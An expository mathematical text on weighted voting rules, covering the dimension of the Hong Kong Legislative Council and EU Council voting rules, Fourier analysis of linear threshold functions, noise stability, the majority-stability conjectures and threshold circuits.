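Averaging the weights of interchangeable voters works for a single weighted rule but not here. It would turn each of the nine rules into "at least three yes votes", so a1, a2 and a3 would win although they carry only one state. A coalition loses if it fails any one of the rules. When its members change places with others, the new coalition may fail a different rule, so no single rule keeps the average weight of these coalitions below its quota.

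The dimension can be very large even for a rule that is easy to state. Suppose again that 40 voters form 20 pairs, and a motion passes if both members of at least one pair support it. The maximal losing coalitions contain one member of each pair, so there are 2^20 of them. If two of them differ in at least two pairs, they could trade members so that each contains a full pair, so no weighted rule that accepts every winning coalition can reject both. Half of the 2^20 coalitions can be chosen so that any two differ in at least two pairs, which makes the dimension at least 2^19. It is exactly 2^19 = 524,288, because one weighted rule can reject two coalitions that differ in a single pair. The same voting rule can also be written as a combination of 20 weighted rules, one per pair, where a motion passes if at least one of them accepts it.

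In this example, voters from different pairs are not comparable. O'Dwyer and Slinko (2016), in *Growth of Dimension in Complete Simple Games*, prove that the dimension can also grow exponentially with the number of voters when every two voters are comparable.

Computing a rule's dimension is hard in general. O'Dwyer and Slinko cite a proof by Deineko and Woeginger that it is NP-hard to decide whether a combination of k given weighted rules has dimension exactly k. Even checking a proposed answer can be slow. Ley and Merkert note that no fast method is likely to exist for deciding whether two sets of weights and quotas give the same rule. Exact values for real institutions have therefore come from arguments that use the structure of a particular rule.

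### Three weighted rules in Hong Kong

Taylor wrote in 1995 that he knew of no real voting system with a dimension of 3 or more. In 2004 Josep Freixas proved that the voting rule of the Council of the European Union under the Treaty of Nice has dimension 3. To pass, a proposal needed enough weighted votes, the support of a majority of the states and, if a member asked for the check, the support of states representing 62% of the EU's population.

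Cheung and Ng (2014), in *A Three-Dimensional Voting System in Hong Kong*, found another voting rule that no single set of weights reproduces. Hong Kong's Legislative Council then had 70 members, 35 elected by geographical constituencies and 35 by functional constituencies, which mostly represent business sectors and professions. A government bill needed a majority of all members, but a bill from an individual member needed a majority in each group. The same set of supporters could therefore win or lose depending on who had proposed the bill. To make the outcome depend only on who votes yes, Cheung and Ng add the government as an imaginary voter that votes yes on its own bills and no on all others.

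If every member votes, three weighted rules together reproduce the result. The first requires 36 of the 70 members. The second gives each geographical member a weight of 1 and the government a weight of 18, with a quota of 18. The third does the same for the functional members. A government bill automatically passes the second and third rules, so only the first affects the outcome.

Cheung and Ng's proof that two rules are not enough averages the weights within each group, for both rules at once. As the nine-voter election shows, this step is not valid for several rules together. Their conclusion is still correct, because the following three losing coalitions are pairwise incompatible:

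- all 35 geographical members and the first 17 functional members, without the government
- the first 17 geographical members and all 35 functional members, without the government
- the government, the last 18 geographical members and 17 functional members, none of whom are in the first coalition

If the first two coalitions exchange a geographical member for a functional one, both have at least 18 members in each group. The third has 35 members, one short of a majority. If it gives the first coalition a functional member in return for two geographical members, the first has 33 geographical and 18 functional members, the third has the government and 36 members, and both win. The third and second coalitions can make the same trade with the groups reversed.

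The Council now has 90 members, according to the Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau's *The Amended Annex I and Annex II to Basic Law* (2021). In votes on members' bills, the 40 members chosen by an Election Committee form one group and the other 50 form the second. The three weighted rules and three incompatible coalitions still work once their numbers are updated, so the dimension remains 3.

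### The Council of the European Union since 2014

Under the Treaty of Lisbon's voting rule, which took effect on 1 November 2014, a proposal in the Council of the European Union normally passes if at least 55% of the member states support it and these states have at least 65% of the EU's population. It also passes if no more than three states oppose it, whatever their population. According to LSE's *The Lisbon Treaty's change to Council voting rules will have important implications* (2014), this last clause limits the power of a few large states to block legislation.

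The EU then had 28 members, so the first condition required 16 states. Kurz and Napel calculated that 30,340,718 of the 268 million possible coalitions win, and that only ten of them win because of the last clause. In each of the ten, only three states are opposed, but those three have more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and the United Kingdom are one such group. Without the clause, two weighted rules would reproduce the voting rule. Adding these ten winning coalitions raises the dimension to 8.

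Small population differences matter in the proofs of the lower bound. Suppose France, the United Kingdom, Poland and Hungary oppose one proposal, and Germany, France, Belgium, Czechia and Sweden oppose another. In 2014, the first group had 35.2% of the population and the second 35.1%, so both proposals fail. If Germany trades places with Poland and Hungary, only Germany, France and the United Kingdom oppose the first proposal, which is too few states to block it. France, Poland, Hungary, Belgium, Czechia and Sweden oppose the second, but they have only 28.7% of the population. Both proposals now pass, so the two losing coalitions are incompatible.

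Kurz and Napel searched for such trades between all pairs of the 4,533 losing coalitions that have 23 or 24 members. The largest set of pairwise incompatible coalitions contained six. Adding the coalition of the 15 largest states, which has one state too few, made seven and proved that the dimension is at least 7. This bound still holds after moderate changes in population, including any movement of up to 2.5 million people between member states. A computer search for weighted rules that each reject many losing coalitions gave an upper bound of 13,368.

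Kober and Weltge (2020), in *Improved lower bound on the dimension of the EU council's voting rules*, raised the lower bound to 8 by using triples of losing coalitions as well as pairs. Three losing coalitions may be able to exchange members and become three winning ones even when no two of them can do so alone. A single weighted rule that accepts every winning coalition then cannot reject all three. Kober and Weltge chose 15 losing coalitions that include many incompatible pairs and five incompatible triples. If seven weighted rules were enough, we could sort these coalitions into seven groups, assigning each to a rule that rejects it, and no group would contain an incompatible pair or triple, but no such sorting exists.

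To show that seven permissible groups cannot include all 15 coalitions, Kober and Weltge assign points to each coalition. The coalitions have 7.5 points in total, and every permissible group except one has at most 1 point. Seven groups other than the exceptional one therefore have at most 7 points, so they cannot include every coalition. If the exceptional group is used, a second set of points gives it 0, every other group at most 1, and all the coalitions together 6⅓. The other six groups then have at most 6 points, so they cannot include all the remaining coalitions.

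### From 13,368 weighted rules to eight

Chen, Cheung and Ng (2019), in *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system*, reduced the upper bound from 13,368 to 24. They replaced the condition "65% of the population or at most three opponents" with a list of weighted rules that a winning coalition must all satisfy. Ten coalitions win only because they have at most three opponents, and all ten contain the 22 smallest states. Chen and colleagues therefore made 22 copies of the population rule and, in each copy, added 33.3 million to the population of a different one of these states.

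The ten special coalitions receive this bonus in every copy, which is just enough for them to pass. A coalition that lacks one of the 22 small states receives no bonus in that state's copy, so it must reach 65% of the population. The copies wrongly pass only one coalition, Germany and France with all 22 small states, which four large states oppose. Another weighted rule, which requires a yes from the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain or Poland, blocks it. The 22 copies, this rule and the requirement of 16 states make 24 rules.

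Ley and Merkert closed the remaining gap in November 2026. They kept the 16-state requirement as one rule and looked for others that weight the 22 smaller states by population and assign new weights only to the six largest. For each of the 64 ways the six largest states can vote, a proposal passes only if the smaller states supporting it have a certain total population. The weighted rules together must give the correct result in every case, with a margin for error that can be as small as three citizens. A computer found seven suitable rules in less than ten seconds.

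One of the seven shows how precisely the weights must be chosen. Germany has weight 80,770,349, France has 65,856,530, and the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain and Poland have 30,533,730 each. The quota is 241,861,457. If only Germany, France and the United Kingdom are opposed, the other 25 states have a total weight of 242,286,840, which is 425,383 above the quota. Malta, the smallest member, has a weight equal to its population of 425,384. If Malta joins the opposition, the total falls one short of the quota and the proposal fails, as it should when four opponents have over 35% of the population.

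Eight weighted rules are enough, and Kober and Weltge's lower bound proves that seven are not, so the dimension is exactly 8 for the 2014 populations. Ley and Merkert's program checks the eight rules with whole-number arithmetic on all 8,248,125 minimal winning and 7,179,233 maximal losing coalitions. Their method does not always find the smallest number of rules, because each of their simplifying assumptions requires an extra rule in some small examples they construct. They know of no major political institution that uses a voting rule with a higher dimension.

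The figure applies when the rule is described by weighted rules that must all accept. If the description may also use OR, Kurz and Napel show that three weighted rules are enough, namely the treaty's three conditions. If it may use only OR, at least 2,000 are necessary.

### The Council without the United Kingdom

The EU has had 27 members since the United Kingdom left in 2020. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, a proposal now normally needs the support of 15 states with 65% of the population, and blocking it still requires at least four states to oppose it. An abstention counts as a vote against. The Council updates the population figures every year. Its *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) puts the 2026 total at 452,162,974 and the 65% threshold at 293,905,933, so a blocking minority must represent more than 158,257,041 people.

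The United Kingdom's departure made the rule more complicated. Germany and France together had 28.9% of the EU's population in 2014 and have 33.6% now. Adding any one of 13 other states, the smallest of which is Bulgaria with 6.4 million people, brings them above 35%. With the 2026 figures, 20 coalitions win only because of the last clause, twice as many as in 2014.

Chen and colleagues anticipated this change by removing the United Kingdom from the 2018 figures, and found a dimension between 8 and 1,362. Their upper bound rises so much because fewer states belong to every special coalition, which leaves 1,348 losing coalitions that each require a separate weighted rule.

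The lower bound of 8 relied on eight pairwise incompatible losing coalitions, but four of them would win with the 2026 figures. For example, Italy, Spain, Poland and Belgium could block a proposal in 2018 but are now about 153,000 people short of doing so. Small changes repair the proof. The table shows the opponents in seven losing coalitions with the 2026 figures.

| States voting against | Their population in millions |
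|---|---|
| Germany, France, Slovakia, Cyprus | 158.58 |
| Germany, Italy, Portugal, Finland | 159.51 |
| Germany, Spain, Hungary, Austria, Ireland, Latvia | 158.62 |
| Germany, Poland, Romania, Netherlands, Luxembourg | 158.89 |
| France, Italy, Netherlands, Hungary, Lithuania | 158.89 |
| France, Spain, Romania, Greece, Sweden, Estonia | 159.13 |
| Italy, Spain, Poland, Belgium, Malta | 158.68 |

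The opponents in any two rows can regroup into three large states, which are too few to block, and a second group whose population is too small to block. For example, the first and last rows regroup into Germany, France and Italy, and six other states with only 105.5 million people. The eighth losing coalition consists of the 14 largest states, one short of the required 15. If it gives any of the other seven coalitions the largest state in that coalition's row and receives two small states in return, both coalitions win. The present rule therefore has a dimension of at least 8.

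The exact value for 27 members is still unknown. Ley and Merkert's method had to consider the 64 ways six large states could vote, because only those six belonged to a trio of opponents with more than 35% of the population. With the 2026 figures, 15 states belong to such a trio, and they can vote in 32,768 ways.

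## How close a threshold rule is to a linear function

An LTF computes a linear score and outputs only its sign. A dictatorship remains linear after this step, because its output is x1. An LTF that depends on two or more inputs is never linear, but it always has a substantial linear part. To measure that part, we write the rule as a sum of products of its inputs.

### The Fourier expansion

For votes of +1 and -1, simple majority of three equals a polynomial:

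Maj_3(x) = (x1 + x2 + x3)/2 - x1x2x3/2.

If a yes vote is 1 and a no vote is -1, the majority of three votes is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2 - x₁x₂x₃/2. Three yes votes give 3/2 - 1/2 = 1, and two yes votes and a no give 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Reversing all the votes reverses the sign of both terms, so the formula is also right when no wins. Only the last term is not linear.

Every Boolean function of n inputs, each +1 or -1, can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs, called its Fourier expansion. The expansion has one coefficient for each of the 2^n sets of inputs, including the empty set, whose product is the constant 1. Each coefficient is the average of f(x) times its product over all 2^n values of x. If we multiply the expansion by one product and take the average, only that product's coefficient remains, because a product times itself is always 1 and two different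 products multiplied together average to zero. They average to zero because some input occurs in only one of them, and that input is +1 as often as -1. The constant and single-input coefficients are therefore the Chow parameters.

The same cancellation shows that the squared coefficients add up to the average of f(x)², which is 1. The low-degree weight of a rule is the part of this total that comes from the constant and the single inputs, so it measures how much of the rule is linear. Maj_3 has four squared coefficients of 1/4, three of them on single inputs, so its low-degree weight is 3/4.

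| Rule | Fourier expansion | Low-degree weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | x1 | 1 |
| AND of two | (-1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2)/2 | 3/4 |
| Maj_3 | (x1 + x2 + x3 - x1x2x3)/2 | 3/4 |
| Maj_5 | 3/8 for each input, -1/8 for each product of three, 3/8 for the product of all five | 45/64 |
| The two voters agree | x1x2 | 0 |

The constant and single-input terms form the linear function closest to the rule, and its average squared error is 1 minus the low-degree weight. For Maj_3 this function is (x1 + x2 + x3)/2. It differs from the output by exactly 1/2 on every input, so the average squared error is 1/4.

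A rule can have a high share just because it is nearly constant. The AND of ten voters is almost always no, and its constant term, -511/512, alone accounts for 99.6% of the weight.

### No LTF falls below one half

Every linear threshold function has a low-degree weight W of at least 1/2, whereas the agreement rule has no linear part. O'Donnell credits the lower bound to Gotsman and Linial, who published it in 1994.

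Let s(x) be the score and L the length of the weight vector, including the threshold. As in the proof of Chow's theorem, the average E|s(x)| is the sum of the threshold and the weights, each multiplied by its Chow parameter. The vector of Chow parameters has length √W, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this sum is at most L√W. Therefore, √W is at least E|s(x)|/L.

Khintchine's inequality supplies the other half of the argument: E|s(x)| is at least L/√2. Together the two give W ≥ 1/2.

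Khintchine's inequality has a short proof by Fourier expansion. We first turn the threshold into the weight of an extra voter. This leaves the average of |s| unchanged, because reversing all the votes does not change |s|. Let n now be the number of voters including the extra one, let h(x) = |s(x)|, and let m be the average of h.

- Flipping voter i changes the score from s to s - 2aixi. The n scores that result from flipping each voter in turn add up to ns - 2s. The n values of h at these neighbouring inputs therefore add up to at least (n - 2)h(x). Multiplying by h(x) and averaging gives at least (n - 2)E[h²].
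- The function h has a Fourier expansion too. Flipping a voter reverses the products that contain it, so adding up the n flips multiplies the coefficient of a product of k inputs by n - 2k. Only even k occur, because h(-x) = h(x). The average in the first step is therefore at most nm² + (n - 4)(E[h²] - m²).

Comparing the two bounds gives E[h²] ≤ 2m². Since E[h²] = L², the average m is at least L/√2.

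Equality holds only when two weights are nonzero and they are equal in size, as in x1 + x2, and such scores tie half the time. If the two weights differ slightly, the heavier voter becomes a dictator. For example, with weights 1.01 and 1, the argument gives a lower bound of only 0.505 on the share, but the true share is 1. If the two weights stay equal and a third voter gets a tiny weight, the rule becomes Maj_3, with a share of 3/4. This suggests that 1/2 is not the best possible bound.

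### Majority and the number 2/π

For Maj_n, the Chow parameters are all equal, as are the weights, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality holds with equality. The linear share is the square of the average of |x1 + ... + xn|/√n. By the central limit theorem, (x1 + ... + xn)/√n approaches a standard normal distribution, whose average absolute value is √(2/π), about 0.798. Majority's linear share therefore approaches 2/π, about 0.637.

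For a given n, the share is n times the square of one voter's influence, and it falls steadily.

| Voters | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 101 | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear share of majority | 0.750 | 0.703 | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.640 | 0.637 |

In the limit, products of three inputs account for another 0.106 of the weight, products of five for 0.048 and products of seven for 0.028. The weight on products of more than k inputs shrinks slowly as k grows. O'Donnell estimates it at about 0.51/√k, which is still about 5% at k = 100.

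Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm conjectured in 1999 that no LTF has a linear share below 2/π. The two extremes fit the conjecture. If the threshold is zero and no weight is large compared with the rest, the score has a nearly bell-shaped distribution and the share is close to 2/π. If one weight dominates, the rule is nearly a dictatorship and the share is close to 1. The conjecture is harder to prove for rules with a few sizeable weights and many small ones.

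If no voter has much influence on a rule, 2/π is also roughly an upper bound on the sum of the rule's squared single-input coefficients. More precisely, if none of these coefficients exceeds a small number θ, the sum is at most 2/π plus a constant times θ. *A Sharp Small-Coefficient Variant of Khintchine's Inequality and the Sharp π/2 Theorem* (Yu, 2026) improves the error term to a constant times θ², which is the best possible order. A function whose sum is close to 2/π is close to an LTF whose weights are the function's own single-input coefficients.

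Progress on the conjecture has come from improving Khintchine's inequality for weights outside its one case of equality. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2012) raised the bound to 1/2 + c for some unspecified constant c > 0. They showed that the average absolute score exceeds L/√2 by an amount proportional to the distance between the weights and the nearest pair of equal weights.

In August 2026, Fang and Wang proved a bound of 0.551 in *A Two-regime Khintchine Inequality and an Improved Bound*. They scale the weight vector to length 1 and consider the sum of the two largest weights.

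- If q is at least 4/3, two voters dominate, and a direct estimate of the coefficients gives a share of at least 0.564.
- If q is between 1 and 4/3, the average absolute score is at least 3/4, so the share is at least 9/16 = 0.5625.
- If q is at most 1, the average absolute score is at least 0.7423, and squaring this gives 0.551.

The AI model GPT-6 found this version of the bound, which improves on the one in the paper's first draft. Refining the estimates in the last case can't raise the overall bound above 9/16, because four equal weights have an average absolute score of exactly 3/4. Small changes to the four weights that break the ties give either Maj_3 or a rule in which one voter prevails unless the other three all vote the other way. Both rules have a share of 3/4, much larger than 9/16, so a proof of a better bound has to use more than the average absolute score. The conjecture remains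 open.

### Errors in the votes

The Fourier expansion also determines how often recording errors change a rule's outcome. Suppose each of the 2^n vote combinations x is equally likely and a faulty machine misrecords each vote independently with probability d. Let y be the recorded votes. The noise stability of f is the average of f(x)f(y), which equals 1 minus twice the probability that the errors change the outcome.

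The standard parameter is ρ = 1 - 2d, the average of xiyi. A product of k inputs at x, multiplied by the same product at y, averages ρ^k, and different products still cancel. If Wk is the total squared coefficient of all products of k inputs, then

noise stability = W0 + ρW1 + ρ²W2 + ... + ρ^n Wn.

Errors in the votes are more likely to change a product of many votes than a product of few. For Maj_3, the stability is 0.75ρ + 0.25ρ³. With errors in 5% of votes, ρ is 0.9 and the stability is 0.857, so the outcome flips with probability 7.1%.

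For a majority of very many voters, the scores at x and y behave like two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ. We can picture them as the projections of one random vector onto two directions separated by an angle with cosine ρ. The probability that the projections have opposite signs is this angle divided by 180 degrees, which equals (2/π) arcsin √d.

| Errors per vote | Dictator flips | Maj_3 flips | Majority of very many flips | Parity of 101 flips |
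|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.15% | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 6.4% | 43.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 7.1% | 14.4% | 50.0% |

Parity is a very unstable rule. Its only term is the product of all the inputs, up to sign, so an error in any one input reverses the outcome. If each of 101 votes independently has a 5% chance of being recorded wrongly, the recorded outcome gives almost no information about the true one.

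### Peres's theorem

When many people vote by majority and each vote flips at random with probability d, the chance that the outcome changes grows like √d. With n voters, the lead is typically about √n votes, and the random flips shift it by about 2√(dn). They therefore change the outcome only when the lead is unusually small, which happens with probability of order √d.

Peres (2004), in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, proved that errors at rate d flip the outcome of any LTF with probability at most a constant times √d, whatever the weights and the number of voters. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm had proved a weaker bound of order d^(1/4). At one error per 10,000 votes, √d is 0.01 and d^(1/4) is 0.1.

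The proof in O'Donnell's book, a simplification by Parikshit Gopalan, needs only a few steps. Let d = 1/m for a whole number m.

1. Draw the votes by tossing fair coins, and assign each voter at random to one of m blocks.
2. Choose one block at random and reverse all its votes. Each voter has a chance of 1/m of being in that block, independently of the others, so this produces exactly the errors we want.
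3. Keep the votes and blocks fixed, and give each block a switch that either leaves its votes alone or reverses them. A block's contribution to the score then equals a fixed number times +1 or -1, so the outcome is an LTF of the m switches.
4. Set the switches at random, which changes nothing because the votes were random anyway. The chance that flipping one random switch changes the outcome is the average influence of the m switches.
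5. In an LTF, influences are Chow parameters up to sign, so their squares add up to at most 1. By Cauchy-Schwarz, m such numbers add up to at most √m, so their average is at most 1/√m = √d.

For other values of d, rounding 1/d down to a whole number weakens the result by a factor of at most √1.5. A sharper bound on the influences reduces the constant to about 0.80 for small d. The constant for majority is 0.64, so the theorem is within about 25% of the best possible result.

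Peres's theorem also limits the part of an LTF that is far from linear. Setting d = 1/k in the stability formula shows that products of k or more inputs carry at most about 2.3/√k of the weight. A rule that combines s LTFs flips at most s times as often as the bound for one LTF allows, so it also has little weight on long products. A learner can therefore approximate the rule from random examples by estimating only the coefficients of short products. When the book appeared in 2014, this was the only known way to show that even an AND of two LTFs can be learned with 1% error in polynomial time.

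A rule can be sensitive to errors even if an extra yes vote never hurts. Suppose voters form groups of 20 and a motion passes if at least one group unanimously votes yes. With random votes and about 727,000 groups, the motion passes half the time. If each vote then has a 5% chance of being flipped, a unanimous group stays unanimous with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. New unanimous groups also appear by accident, and the outcome flips with probability about 36%. As the groups get larger, and their number grows to keep the motion passing half the time, the flip probability approaches 50%.

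### Majority as the most and the least stable rule

Random errors in the votes change the outcome less often under a dictator than under any large majority. The Majority Is Stablest theorem, which Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz published in 2010, covers rules without powerful voters. If a Boolean function outputs yes half the time and no voter has influence above a small number t, its noise stability at any correlation ρ between 0 and 1 is at most (2/π) arcsin ρ, plus an error that vanishes as t goes to zero. So no such rule, weighted or not, resists errors noticeably better than a large majority. As ρ approaches zero, the theorem gives the 2/π ceiling on the linear share.

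*Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) adds a robust version, in which any rule with near-optimal stability must be close to a linear threshold function. The paper applies this result to Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them.

Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm also conjectured, in the other direction, that for odd n simple majority is the least stable LTF at every error rate. The rule sgn(2x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4 + x5), with Chow parameters 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, refutes this. Its linear share is 11/16 = 0.6875, compared with 45/64 ≈ 0.7031 for Maj_5. When ρ is small, the single-input term dominates the stability formula, so the rule with the smaller linear share is less stable. Jain (2017) published this calculation in *A Counterexample to the "Majority Is Least Stable" Conjecture*, then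 learned that Sivakanth Gopi had refuted the conjecture in 2013 and that Steven Heilman and Daniel Kane had also refuted it.

The rule differs from Maj_5 on only two of the 32 inputs, those where the two heavier voters stand together against the other three. Working out all the coefficients gives

stability of Maj_5 - stability of the rule = (ρ/64)(1 - ρ²)(1 - 5ρ²).

The rule flips more often than Maj_5 when ρ is below 1/√5, meaning more than 27.6% of the votes are wrong. At an error rate of 40%, the rule flips with probability 43.02% and Maj_5 with probability 42.90%.

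*On The "Majority is Least stable" Conjecture* (Biswas and Sarkar, 2022) shows that the conjecture is true for one and three voters and false for every larger odd number. Some of its counterexamples have a clearly smaller share than majority. With nine voters, three each of weights 8, 9 and 10, and a threshold of 10, the share is 0.652, compared with 0.673 for Maj_9. With 25 voters, a similar rule has a share of 0.641, compared with 0.649 for majority. All these shares are above 2/π, so they do not contradict the other conjecture.

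*When Majority Fails* (Kamath, Kumar and Manurangsi, 2026) determines almost exactly the error rates at which the conjecture that majority is the least stable LTF fails. For an odd number n of voters, with n at least 5, majority is the least stable of all LTFs that answer yes half the time if the error rate is below 4/((n + 7)(n - 1)), but not if the rate is between 4/((n - 3)² + 6) and one half. For 101 voters, these limits are 0.037% and 0.042%, so the conjecture fails at almost every error rate below one half.

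But the failure is tiny. For 101 voters, the proof uses Gopi's rule, which can be written with weight 97 for 51 voters and 99 for the other 50. It differs from simple majority only when everyone in one group votes against everyone in the other. Its stability differs from majority's by less than 10^(-29).

Gopi had already stated a refined conjecture that replaces the majority of n voters with the limit for large n. Under this conjecture, every balanced LTF, meaning one that answers yes half the time, has a stability of at least (2/π) arcsin ρ. This would imply the conjecture about the linear share. Dividing by ρ and letting ρ go to zero gives a share of at least 2/π for balanced LTFs, and turning the threshold into an extra voter extends this bound to all other LTFs.

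### When votes go missing

Errors can also erase votes instead of reversing them. Suppose Alice sees all n random votes and computes f(x), where f is a Boolean function that outputs yes half the time. Bob sees each vote with probability p, knows which ones are missing, and tries to guess Alice's answer. Which f gives Bob the best chance?

If p is above one half, a dictator is best. For p below one half and odd n, O'Donnell and John Wright conjectured in 2012 that majority is best. Replacing each missing vote with 0 in the Fourier expansion of f gives the average of f(x) over the votes Bob can't see. Bob's best guess is right with probability (1 + A)/2, where A is the average absolute value of this quantity.

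Ivanisvili and Xie (2025), in *Counterexample to majority optimality in NICD with erasures*, refuted the conjecture in October 2025. (NICD stands for non-interactive correlation distillation, the general problem of agreeing on a bit without communicating.) They asked OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to look for counterexamples in a public list of open problems from the Simons Institute. After some numerical experiments, including a brute-force search, the model proposed the following rule for five voters and p = 0.4:

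f(x) = sgn(x1 - 3x2 + x3 - x4 + 3x5).

Ivanisvili and Xie then verified the result by hand. The proposed rule has A = 0.43024, compared with 0.42904 for Maj_5, so Bob guesses correctly 71.51% of the time instead of 71.45%.

Reversing x2 and x4 and renumbering the voters turns this function into sgn(2x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4 + x5), because weights 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 give the same rule. The values of A also equal the two flip probabilities at an error rate of 40%. Kamath and colleagues explain that, for Gopi's rules, the advantage over majority in A at a given p equals the excess in flip probability at an error rate of p, so one rule refutes both conjectures.

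So for every odd n from 5 up, majority is not the best choice when p is between 4/((n - 3)² + 6) and one half. It is the best when p is below 2/((n + 2)(n - 1)), and for three voters it is the best at every p below one half. Kamath and colleagues conjecture that A never exceeds (2/π) arcsin √p for p below one half, the value for a majority of very many voters. At p = 0.4 this bound is 0.4359, slightly above the five-voter counterexample's value.

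## What it takes to express the rest: products and layers

The rule "the two voters agree" has no linear part, and no weights on the two votes can express it. The single product x1x2 can, because it is +1 when the votes agree and -1 when they differ. The agreement rule is sgn(x1x2), and the exclusive or (XOR) is sgn(-x1x2). Another way to go beyond a weighted sum of the votes is to feed the outputs of several LTFs into another LTF.

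### Products as extra inputs

A polynomial threshold function is the sign of a polynomial in the inputs. Each input is 1 or −1, so its square is always 1 and only products of distinct inputs matter. The degree of the polynomial is the number of inputs in its longest product, and polynomials of degree 1 give the LTFs. A rule's threshold degree is the smallest degree of a polynomial whose sign expresses the rule.

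The rule "all four inputs are equal" has threshold degree 2. It is

f(x) = sgn(-3 + x1x2 + x1x3 + x1x4 + x2x3 + x2x4 + x3x4).

If all four votes agree, every product is +1 and the score is 3. If one voter dissents, three products are +1 and three are -1, so the score is -3. If the vote splits two-two, the products add up to -2 and the score is -5. A degree-1 polynomial cannot represent this rule, because the rule treats all voters alike and its output changes twice as the number of yes votes rises.

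If we treat each product as an extra input, the score is again a weighted sum, so every method for learning weights still applies. Given only x1 and x2, the perceptron repeats the same four mistakes forever on the agreement rule. With x1x2 as a third input and the examples in the same order, it makes two corrections, reaches the score -2 + 2x1x2 and stops.

The number of weights grows quickly with the degree of the polynomial. With 20 inputs, a polynomial of degree 1 has 21 weights, one of degree 2 has 211, and one of degree 5 has 21,700. With no limit on the degree, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576.

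### Parity and the highest degree

Degree n is enough for every rule on n inputs, because the Fourier expansion writes the rule itself as a sum of products. Minsky and Papert, who introduced the threshold degree in 1969 under the name "order", used symmetry to prove that parity needs degree n.

Suppose a polynomial of degree d gives parity without ties. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, so we can average the polynomial over all orderings and still get parity. After averaging, all products of k different inputs have the same coefficient, so the score depends only on the number of yes votes, Y. The sum of all these products is a polynomial in Y of degree at most k. For example, the sum for pairs is ((2Y - n)² - n)/2. The averaged score is therefore a polynomial in Y of degree at most d.

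As Y runs from 0 to n, parity changes value n times. The score must cross zero between each pair of consecutive values of Y, so it has at least n roots. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so d is at least n.

The same argument gives the threshold degree of every rule that depends only on the number of yes votes, Y. If the output changes r times as Y increases, the threshold degree is exactly r, since a polynomial in Y with one root at each change has the right sign.

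A rule of high degree can still have a short formula. Parity, for example, is a single product of all n inputs, up to sign. Inner product mod 2 has 2n inputs in n pairs and answers yes if an odd number of pairs have two yes votes, but any polynomial that expresses it has at least 2^n terms, however large its coefficients.

The proof resembles that of Chow's theorem. Up to sign, the rule is a product of n factors (1 - x - y - xy)/2, one for each pair (x, y), so all its Fourier coefficients are 2^(-n) in absolute value. Suppose a polynomial with s terms gives the rule without ties, and let c be its largest absolute coefficient.

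- Multiplying the score by the product that has this coefficient and averaging leaves only the coefficient. The average absolute score is therefore at least c.
- The average absolute score equals the average of the output times the score. This is the sum of the polynomial's coefficients, each multiplied by the rule's Fourier coefficient for the same product, so it is at most sc/2^n.

Together these give s ≥ 2^n. With 20 pairs, the polynomial needs more than a million terms.

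### An LTF of LTFs

XOR means that at least one voter says yes but not both. An OR unit and an AND unit can test these two conditions, and a third unit can combine the results:

- h1 = sgn(x1 + x2 + 1), the OR of the votes
- h2 = sgn(x1 + x2 - 1), the AND of the votes
- output = sgn(h1 - h2 - 1)

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | Output score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | no |
| +1, -1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | yes |
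| -1, +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | yes |
| -1, -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | no |

This is a two-layer network. Its first layer draws two parallel lines across the square of possible votes, and the output unit accepts the strip between them. Complexity theorists call such networks threshold circuits.

The election with three states of three voters, which no single set of weights reproduces, is also a two-layer network:

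f = sgn(sgn(a1 + a2 + a3) + sgn(b1 + b2 + b3) + sgn(c1 + c2 + c3)).

A combination of weighted rules that must all accept is a two-layer network whose output unit is an AND. The dimension of a voting rule is therefore the smallest number of first-layer units that can represent it with an AND output. With a different output unit, the first layer can be smaller. The election, for example, has dimension 9 but needs only three first-layer units if the output unit takes a majority.

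The Council of the European Union shows the same effect. With 28 members and the 2014 populations, its rule has dimension 8, because the eight weighted rules that Ley and Merkert found in November 2026 match Kober and Weltge's lower bound. Any proposal with at most three opponents has enough states, so a proposal passes if it has enough states (h1) and either enough population (h2) or at most three opponents (h3). This rule is sgn(2h1 + h2 + h3 - 1), where each h is 1 if its condition holds and -1 if not. The score is at least 1 if h1 and one of the others hold, and at most -1 otherwise. Three first-layer units are therefore enough, and the formula also fits the present Council of 27.

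*Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* studies functions that accept an input when at least k of m LTFs accept it. When k = m, all of them must accept.

### How wide the first layer must be

Two layers can express every rule if the first is wide enough, as in Rosenblatt's perceptron with one association unit for every possible picture. For each input c that should give yes, we add a first-layer unit sgn(c1x1 + ... + cnxn + 1 - n). Its score is 1 when x equals c and at most -1 otherwise, so it detects only c. The output unit takes the OR of all these units. If more than half of the inputs give yes, we can use fewer units by detecting the no inputs and reversing the output, so 2^(n-1) first-layer units are enough.

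Most rules cannot do much better. *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (Kane and Williams, 2015) shows that a randomly chosen rule almost certainly needs on the order of 2^n/n² units. The proof counts networks with s first-layer units, each of which is one of at most 2^(n²) LTFs. Once these are fixed, Chow's argument applies to the output unit, with the first-layer outputs in place of the votes, so the final rule f is determined by s + 1 averages, E[f] and one E[f·h] for each first-layer unit h. Each average can take only 2^n + 1 values. For n = 20, networks with fewer than about 2,500 first-layer units cannot represent all 2^(2^20) rules.

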